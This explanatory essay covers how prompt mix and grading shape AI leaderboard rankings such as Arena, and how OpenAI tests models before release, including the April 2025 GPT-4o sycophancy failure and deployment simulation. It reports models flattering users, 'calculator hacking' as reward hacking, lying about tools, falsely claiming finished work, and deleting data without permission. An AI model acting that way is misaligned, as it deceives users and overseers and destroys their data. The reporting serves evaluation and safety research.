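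The company has 103 prompts, but a third of the score now depends on three of them.

Reweighting also carries over any mistakes in the grades. In the BenchHub experiment, the scoring program at first couldn't read 98% of the Korean answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and marked them wrong. No choice of weights could have corrected that model's score. The researchers had to improve the program and regrade the answers.

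Reweighting also cannot test the effect of prompts that nobody has written, because there are no grades to reweight. A researcher could try 100,000 sets of weights on the company's coding and writing results and report that B's position holds under all of them, without learning how the models respond to people in crisis.

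## Leaderboards where users write the prompts

A leaderboard that lets visitors write the prompts can collect ones its builders would not have thought of. The best-known example is Arena, which was called LMArena for a time. Its mix of prompts results from what all its visitors submit, without any of them choosing the overall mix.

### How votes become scores

After comparing two anonymous answers to their own prompt, visitors vote for one, declare a tie or mark both as bad. As Arena explains, it turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. On Arena, each AI model has one score, *R*, and the probability that model A beats model B is

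$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning.

The prompt doesn't appear in this formula. Arena looks for the scores that best fit all the votes together. With only two models, the best-fitting gap is the one that matches A's overall win rate, *P*, which is an average over prompts:

$$P = \sum_k w_k p_k, \qquad R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10}\frac{P}{1-P}$$

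Here $w_k$ is the share of votes on category *k*, and $p_k$ is the share of those votes that A wins. Suppose visitors prefer B on 60% of coding prompts and A on 60% of writing prompts. If 70% of the votes are on coding, B wins 54% of all votes and leads by 28 rating points. If a different mix of visitors puts 70% of the votes on writing, A leads by 28 points, even though preferences within each category haven't changed.

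Arena adjusts its scores for some imbalances. Since July 2025, it has given less weight to votes on frequently shown models, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Its policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, describes the scores as unbiased regardless of how often the site shows each model. Arena also adjusts for style, such as an answer's length and formatting. Neither adjustment is meant to produce a particular mix of topics. Readers can filter the ranking by category, but Arena shows the overall ranking by default.

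### What visitors ask

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes cast on 53 models from April to July 2025. They had a language model briefly describe each prompt, sorted the descriptions into 400 clusters and grouped the clusters into 53 topics. About 30% of the prompts concerned software or AI. More than 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner on 79% of these. Variants of the question "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?", which people use to test models, appeared 205 times.

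The greetings make up less than 1% of the prompts and the strawberry question about 0.15%, so neither can move the scores much. The large share of software prompts matters far more, and it may affect votes on other subjects too. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied Scale Showdown, another leaderboard that uses people's own prompts, and found that profession shapes both what people ask and which models they prefer. If many of Arena's visitors are programmers, the votes on recipes may partly reflect programmers' tastes.

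LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the same collection of votes. Coding accounts for 26% of recent prompts, creative writing for 12% and mathematics for 7%. The prompts are in more than 100 languages, and slightly more than half are in English. The reported mix also depends on how the prompts are labelled. The share labelled "instruction following" fell largely because Arena switched to a stricter language model to label them.

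Visitors also grade the answers, and they sometimes miss mistakes. Jung and colleagues examined 2,143 mathematics problems for which two language models agreed about whether each answer was correct. In 23% of these, one answer was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. They tended to miss errors in precise calculations, such as taxes and square roots. When both answers were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, so something other than correctness must have decided those votes. Arena's prompts therefore expose mathematical errors, but its scores only partly reflect them.

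### How ranks change with the topic

Jung and colleagues also ranked the models by win rate within each topic and compared each topic's ranking with the overall one. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was 0.76 for simple questions, 0.70 for the visible parts of websites, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis.

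None of the eight Claude models was in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax's minimax-m1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30.

Some of the movement between topics is probably chance. An average topic has about 2,600 votes, which gives each model roughly 70 decisive votes, so a win rate within a topic has a standard error of about six percentage points. The mathematics result is far too lopsided to be chance. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, win rates also don't adjust for the strength of a model's opponents, so these ranks may differ from the ones Arena published.

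Arena's own figures provide a clearer example. Since November 2025, it has published a separate ranking for "expert" prompts, the 5.5% that require the deepest reasoning and most specific knowledge. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares two models in December 2025:

| | All prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

The models are almost level overall, but on expert prompts Opus has about a 65% chance of beating Grok. If their win rates on each kind of prompt stayed the same, they would tie overall once expert prompts accounted for about 10% of the votes. A modest increase in specialist users could therefore have put Opus ahead.

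### Repeated prompts

Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts had no close match on any earlier day. Many of the repeats were greetings (2.1% of all prompts) or came from people who gave the same prompt to several pairs of models in one day. Others were popular test questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". These test questions become more common when a company releases a new model.

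In July 2025, Arena strengthened its rule for removing duplicates. It counts how often each prompt appears and keeps only a limited number of votes on each of the most frequent 0.5%. This removes about 10% of all votes. The rule finds duplicates by comparing hashes, short codes that normally match only when two texts are identical, so it can probably miss reworded versions of a question.

Removing duplicates makes sense for greetings, because people who type "hi" rarely need to know which model answers it better. But a prompt can also be frequent because many people need the answer. If thousands of visitors asked the same question about a common medicine, removing duplicates would reduce that question's weight too.

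### Training for Arena's prompts

Developers can benefit from knowing what Arena's visitors tend to ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that 7.3% of a sample of prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

To estimate the benefit, they trained three versions of a small model on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from Arena comparisons. They tested each version on MMLU and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors. For Arena-Hard, a language model judged whether each version's answers were better than those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

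| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to Arena's kind of prompt.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the experiment didn't measure performance on Arena, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts with an automated judge, whereas Arena has new prompts and human voters. LMArena is right that the size of the gain on Arena-Hard doesn't show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for models trained on this kind of data.

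The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from the prompts. Arena data may be better material for learning to chat than the data it replaced, and MMLU is a poor test of that because its questions are multiple-choice. A better check would be to test the model on open-ended questions from a different source. If the win rate rose just as much there, the model would have become better at chatting in general.

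### When the visitors change

The mix of prompts on Arena also changes over time. Singh and colleagues report that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian prompts grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025.

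Arena's design decisions also change the mix of prompts. Since May 2026, the leaderboard has included votes from ordinary chats that the site converts into comparisons. Arena reports that the prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder and to involve more coding.

Drift in the prompts also causes a problem when Arena stops showing a model to visitors, because the model's old votes still count. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% of the time on the second. The prompts gradually shifted from mostly the first task to mostly the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the models' ranking.

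The reason is clearest when the switch between tasks is complete. If D stays, B wins 90% of their early comparisons and 20% of the later ones, or 55% overall, which gives B a 35-point lead. If D leaves halfway, B's win rate against it stays at 90%, which gives B a 382-point lead. The researchers invented these win rates, so the simulation shows how drift can distort a ranking but not how much it has distorted Arena's.

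### How much leverage extra prompts have

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, measured how far a model can rise when one kind of prompt becomes more common. They used an older collection of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added copies of existing votes in that language, up to about 10% of the total. The added votes recorded real preferences, so only the mix of languages changed.

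Adding prompts in one language raised some models by as many as 15 places. Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th with extra Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 38th to 23rd with extra Croatian ones. As few as 500 added votes moved some models. Adding prompts of one type, such as creative or mathematical ones, also raised models, by up to 14 places.

These are the largest movements, and the method may exaggerate them. The researchers considered every language with at least 20 votes and chose the best one for each model. A model can do well by luck in a sample as small as 20 votes, and copying the votes repeats that lucky result thousands of times. New Hungarian prompts might therefore help Reka Core less than the copies did.

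The collection is also much smaller than Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of extra prompts needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes, so 10% would now mean more than 500,000 extra prompts. But some of Arena's specialised leaderboards, such as those for coding and search, have only about 100,000 votes and would need far fewer. The mix of prompts can also change a lot without anyone trying to help a particular model. For example, the growth in Russian prompts was larger than the 10% in this experiment.

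### When a category ranking is too noisy

A buyer could avoid the overall mix by looking only at the category they care about, but then fewer votes are available. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, examined how much such rankings can show. They extended the Bradley–Terry model so that a model's score depends on the prompt:

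$$\theta_i(x) = \beta_{0i} + \sum_t x_t\,\beta_{it}$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the prompt has tag *t*, such as "code" or "creativity", and 0 otherwise. The number $\beta_{it}$ is how much that tag raises or lowers model *i*'s score, and $\beta_{0i}$ is that model's score on a prompt with no tags.

The researchers applied this to ten models and ten tags, using the 2025 data that Jung and colleagues analysed. They calculated a 95% range for each rank. A model's best rank in that range is one more than the number of models that are reliably better, and its worst is ten minus the number that are reliably worse. The table gives the estimated rank and range for five of the models on prompts with a single tag.

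| Model | Code | Mathematics | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 1 (1–7) | 4 (2–9) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (1–7) | 3 (2–7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 4 (1–7) | 7 (2–9) |
| Grok 4 | 5 (3–8) | 2 (1–7) | 1 (1–2) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 9 (7–10) | 10 (10) |

Across the ten models and ten tags, 87 of the 100 ranges cover at least half of the places, and only six cover three or fewer. The data identify a single best model, Grok 4, for only one tag, "specificity". Weak models, such as Amazon Nova Pro, are easier to identify.

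Combining tags gave sharper results. For complex coding tasks, Qwen-Max ranked second (range 1–3) and Grok 4 last, with no other rank plausible. For creative tasks, Grok 4 was clearly first and Qwen-Max ninth (4–10). These results depend on the assumption that tag effects add up. Grok 4 ranked fifth on code alone and fell to last only when the formula added the effects of five other tags. If those effects don't simply add, its true rank could be higher, a possibility the range doesn't account for.

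Long prompts were the least informative. In an older dataset with five models, GPT-4-1106 was clearly first on prompts shorter than 131 tokens. Beyond 1,127 tokens, or roughly 850 words, any of the five could have held any rank, so that ranking would not have helped someone choose a model to summarise long reports.

A rough calculation shows how many votes a comparison needs. If two models of similar strength meet *n* times and every vote has a winner, the 95% margin of error on the gap between their scores is about

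$$\frac{680}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ points}$$

Detecting a gap of 100 points therefore takes about 46 votes, a gap of 20 points about 1,160, and a gap of 5 points about 18,500. Arena needs fewer direct comparisons between two models than this because their results against shared opponents also help estimate the gap.

Smaller categories have wider margins of error. If a category has a share *w* of the votes, its margins are about 1/√*w* times as wide as those for the whole set. In an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank* that uses the 2025 data, OpenAI's o3 has a margin of 6.5 points either way. In a category with 5.5% of those votes, the margin would be about 28 points, but the second- and tenth-place models are only 37 points apart. The live leaderboard has many more votes, so its larger categories are much more reliable.

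Arena publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's score to show the range of ranks the model could hold given the margins of error. It treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. A buyer can apply the same rule within a category. If two models' spreads overlap there, the ranking is too noisy to choose between them, and price or speed is a better reason to pick one.

### The case for open prompting

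LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, argued that a continuous stream of new prompts would prevent models from seeing the test in training. The evidence mostly supports this. About three-quarters of each day's prompts are new, and in Arena's study fewer than 1% of prompts also appeared in popular benchmarks. Developers therefore can't memorise the answers as easily as they could for a published exam. New prompts do less to stop developers from training for the usual mix of topics, because that mix changes more slowly than the individual questions.

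Open prompting also gives Arena breadth. Visitors ask about home repairs, song lyrics and local travel in more than 100 languages, and few benchmark builders would write tests for all of these. Many visitors also want a useful answer, so they have a reason to read both replies. Visitors don't have that reason when they send a greeting or ask the strawberry question, whose answer they already know.

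LMSYS also believed that an open site would attract people who represent users in general, which is the weakest part of the case. Jung and colleagues think the large share of software prompts reflects a group whose needs may differ substantially from other people's. They add that similar collections of chatbot conversations have the same skew, so Arena may represent enthusiastic chatbot users fairly well. It is probably much less representative of people who rarely use chatbots.

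Some prompts are unlikely to appear on Arena no matter how many people use it. Arena publishes some conversations after removing personal details, so lawyers and doctors have good reason not to paste in a client's or patient's file. Someone thinking of suicide is also unlikely to ask two anonymous models for help and then vote on their replies.

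## Failures and forecasts in deployed systems

People bring ordinary chatbots many private matters that they rarely raise on Arena. A developer can study how a released model handles these matters and compare the results with those of its pre-release tests. OpenAI has published accounts of an update that passed its tests but failed in use, and of a method it now uses to forecast failures before release.

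### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it flattered them. When one jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes more dangerous cases, including one where the chatbot endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

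OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add details in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed datasets | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
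| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Among the best of many candidate versions |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users try the new version | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Experienced testers' impressions | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

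None of the evaluations that OpenAI used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. Suitable tests existed, including one that Anthropic had developed in 2022 and two public sets of sycophancy prompts that Georgetown Law lists. Sycophancy was also against OpenAI's own Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave.

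The two accounts differ on how clearly the problem was identified in testing. According to OpenAI, the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. According to both accounts, the company released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it.

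### Prompts, graders or the decision

The A/B test probably had suitable prompts. Its users typed whatever they liked, so they must have given the model many chances to flatter them. But the same users also graded the responses, and someone who enjoys being told that their idea is brilliant may well click thumbs up. This was an unusually bad failure of grading coverage, because the graders could reward the flattery.

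Training had a similar bias. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A test that relies on users' approval is poorly suited to detecting whether a model has learned to seek approval too much.

The flaw in the offline evaluations is less clear. OpenAI describes them as not "broad or deep enough", which could mean too few prompts that invite flattery, graders that didn't penalise it, or both. Adding prompts about business plans would not have helped if the graders scored only how useful the suggestions were.

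OpenAI's decision was also at fault, because people inside the company had noticed that something was wrong. OpenAI gave good test results more weight than their impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". A sycophancy score would have made the choice easier, but managers could still have decided that users' enthusiasm mattered more.

The company faced a similar trade-off when it withdrew the update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it returned to a version from March that was also somewhat sycophantic, because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company used no formula to weigh sycophancy against those gains, but it implicitly weighed them when it chose a version.

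OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

The company also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The target distribution had changed, but the company had not updated its evaluations to match.

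### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A sycophancy test can prevent a repeat of the GPT-4o failure, but the next update may go wrong in some other way. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which starts from real conversations instead of a list of known faults. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

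1. **Sample.** The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Forecast.** The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for grading each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
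5. **Check.** After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

For example, some models tell users that they will keep working in the background when they can't. The grader flagged this in about 12 of every 100,000 simulated replies from GPT-5.4, and that rate was the forecast. The rate after release was 8.3 per 100,000.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content or conversations that OpenAI's rules restrict, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine concern honesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sycophancy is not one of the 20, although two cover encouraging delusions and emotional dependence. OpenAI may test for it separately, but in this study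 only the audit could have revealed a more general tendency to flatter.

The researchers excluded several kinds of conversation:

- those of users who don't allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data;
- temporary chats;
- conversations with file attachments;
- use by OpenAI's employees and by customers of ChatGPT Enterprise;
- use through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or through the interface that lets other companies build on its models.

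The forecasts therefore describe personal, mostly text-based use of ChatGPT.

Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and change its behaviour. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify evaluations, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. It did the same for at least 98.9% of the samples from every group of traditional evaluations, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

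### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a set of "challenging prompts", real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. If a new model fails on more of them than its predecessor, an evaluator might expect the fault to become more common in use. Williams and colleagues compared this approach with simulation across three releases and nine categories of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%).

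The paper's appendix makes the gap look smaller. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the set predicted no change each time. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. A set that every model passes has a weakness, but developers can fix it by adding harder prompts. Evaluators also can't know before a release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, including small changes, simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

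Simulation can also forecast how often a fault will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

The researchers' main preregistered hypothesis failed. They expected simulation to be more accurate than assuming that each fault would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The table shows five of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

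| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation did better than a forecast of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly worse. By a simpler measure of error, it did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine, where the no-change forecast was already fairly close.

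The scoring rule also influenced the result. If *p* is the forecast rate and *q* the actual rate, the loss for a category is

$$-\left[q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

The researchers averaged this over the categories, but the categories did not count equally, because an error on a common fault adds more loss than the same relative error on a rare one. The forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low and the one for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, yet fabricated facts added more loss. Without the fabricated-facts category, simulation would have had the better average. Dropping a category after seeing the results would not be a fair test, but the hypothesis's failure is weaker evidence against simulation than it first appears.

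Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, and revised them in April, after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at its real rates. They later corrected two mistakes that had favoured simulation. Simulation still gave better rate estimates than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but they don't present this as a confirmed prediction because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

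### Calculator hacking

The fault that was forecast least accurately is also the best evidence for the audit. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what its developers intended. OpenAI had no category for this misbehaviour because it was new. A grader that checked only whether the calculation was correct would have missed it.

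The researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release using older conversations and found that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking beforehand. The old conversations only needed to include requests that gave the new model an opportunity to do this, not examples of the fault itself. Random sampling provided the range of prompts, while the open-ended audit could identify faults outside a fixed list of categories.

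This is one success with a fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about. As a further check, they audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kinds of misbehaviour. By their calculation, this rules out any new kind that occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, provided the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times and there are no more than ten new kinds.

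Even after OpenAI had a grader for calculator hacking, it forecast the rate badly. Its simulation predicted a fall from 11.0 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate rose to 35.2.

To find the cause, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. Let *r*(5.4 → 5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers in GPT-5.2's conversations, *r*(5.4 → 5.4) the rate when it answers again in its own, and *r*(5.4) the real rate. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

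$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor is the error from using an older mix of conversations, and the second is the error from running the model in a simulated environment instead of the live product. The second caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the simulation error came mainly from a difference, since fixed, between their system for generating replies and ChatGPT's.

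The older mix of prompts therefore caused less forecast error than the environment, at least between two models released about three months apart. But the mix still mattered. Rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than between models, perhaps partly because OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions. The researchers now think the most recent conversations probably give the best forecasts.

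OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a simulation in which the company saw no calculator hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation has improved, but after the earlier underestimate this result is only modestly reassuring. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation so much in the meantime. For that release, it therefore could not carry out the fifth step, which is the main safeguard against an inaccurate simulation.

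### Simulating coding agents

The environment is an even bigger problem for agents, because each action depends on files, websites and earlier commands. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

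In the realism test, a judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session. At first, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model also had the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

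In a later simulation of internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission, than GPT-5.5 did. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of the model, it found an increase of similar size. This supports the forecast, but employees' coding work may differ from that of outside customers. By September 2026, OpenAI was using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation of GPT-6 Astra.

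### Finding faults from users' reactions

Developers can also look for unknown faults after a release by studying how users respond. In Sheahan (2026), *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, language models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood is getting worse, check whether the chatbot caused this, and group similar cases. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec.

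In one case, a user asked a chatbot for a spreadsheet program to delete certain data, but didn't make clear whether they meant a few cells or whole rows. Without asking, the chatbot wrote a program that deleted whole rows and made no backup, and the user complained that all their data was gone. A grader reading only the first reply might have approved the program, because the user's intention became clear only later. In another case, the chatbot ended eight replies in a row by offering to do the next step instead of doing it. One such offer looks polite, so a test that grades single replies would probably miss the problem.

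The method can sometimes also detect harm to people other than the user. One user wanted help making a girl cry and became anxious when she didn't reply. The search found the conversation because of the user's anxiety, and the judge model then identified the advice about manipulating her as the fault. If the user had been cheerful, the search might have missed the conversation.

Sycophancy is hard to find this way for the same reason. A flattered user may stay happy throughout the conversation, as the April 2025 A/B test suggests. Searching for conversations where the user's mood worsens and counting thumbs-up clicks both depend on users disliking what harms them.

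### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether public conversations can substitute for them. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, and had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies. They then compared the rates of 19 faults in these replies with the rates in real use.

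WildChat gave rough but useful forecasts. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, covering three of the models, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given fault about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking by GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use.

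It was weakest on six faults that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents' work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other faults. That ratio probably exaggerates the usual difference, because the average error was only a factor of 3.6 across a group of eight faults that includes all six. Larger errors on these six still make sense, because the sampled conversations offer few opportunities to mishandle a long task. About two-thirds of them contain at most two messages from the user, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

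Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. Without that reasoning, the average forecast error across the eight faults rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most in forecasts of how often models conceal uncertainty, where it became about three times as large.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged each reply for any kind of misalignment. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for serious misbehaviour in invented conversations. The two rankings of these 11 models had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs.

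This is surprising, because WildChat uses mostly brief, everyday chats, while Petri uses scenarios designed to provoke deception or resistance to oversight. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Models that behave well in everyday conversation may also behave well when the stakes are high, in which case WildChat measures more than everyday behavior. Alternatively, common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, may largely determine Petri's total score, and therefore its ranking, if models differ a lot in those faults and only slightly in attempts to undermine oversight.

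The researchers don't know which explanation is right. They could test this by ranking the models on Petri's most serious categories alone and checking whether WildChat still predicts the order. If it didn't, buyers could not treat a good score on everyday prompts, or a good Petri total, as strong evidence about sabotage or deception.

The agreement may also have simpler causes. Both sets of scores show a similar trend over time, and if newer models do better on both tests, the rankings will agree even if the tests measure different things. For some Petri scores, Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the model's name from its release date. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

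### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A simulation can estimate a fault's rate only if the fault appears in the sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to forecast failures from prompts that all seem to produce safe answers. The rule of three uses only the fact that no failure occurred, while this paper also measures how close each prompt came to producing one.

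They call this the prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows a certain behaviour if someone runs the prompt once. A prompt that produces a refusal may still have one chance in 10,000 of producing harmful instructions. Such chances add up. If *n* prompts have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

With 10,000 prompts that each have a one in 10,000 chance, this is about 63%.

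Prompts differ, however, and the most dangerous ones often account for much of the risk. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a simple pattern among the most dangerous prompts:

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

The constants *c* and *k* come from fitting a line to the ten highest probabilities in a small test. Suppose that in a test with 1,000 prompts, the top one in 100 reaches a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the top one in 1,000 reaches one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the forecasts are as follows.

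| Number of prompts | Forecast probability for the most dangerous prompt |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 |

A developer could therefore learn from 1,000 apparently safe prompts that a much larger number would probably include one that fails quite often.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of a specific harmful answer or keyword directly from the model's internal probabilities, which takes much less computation than running each prompt thousands of times. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all test sizes. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since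 the true probability behind a forecast of one in 1,000 could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100. But such a forecast can still show a developer that a model is less safe than a test with no failures suggests.

The method underestimated the risk in 34% of these forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve. It also worked for forecasting whether any of up to 90,000 sets of instructions would lead a model to choose an option such as seeking power. This test used multiple-choice questions, so its results may not apply to agents that act freely.

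Jones and colleagues used the same kind of prompts in the small and large tests of every experiment. They didn't test what happens when the kind changes, for example when attackers adapt to a new model. Their forecasts can extend a test to many more prompts of the same kind, but they can't show how the model will respond to other kinds. Someone also has to choose which behaviour to test for, so a developer who had never thought of calculator hacking could not have measured its elicitation probability.

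### What past conversations leave out

People make some requests only once a new model can handle them, so a random sample of past conversations contains few of these. For example, hardly anyone asks a chatbot to manage their bank account until it can. Uses can also change without a new tool, as the growth in personal advice before the GPT-4o update shows. Williams and colleagues' results come from successive models in one series, and they warn that these results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

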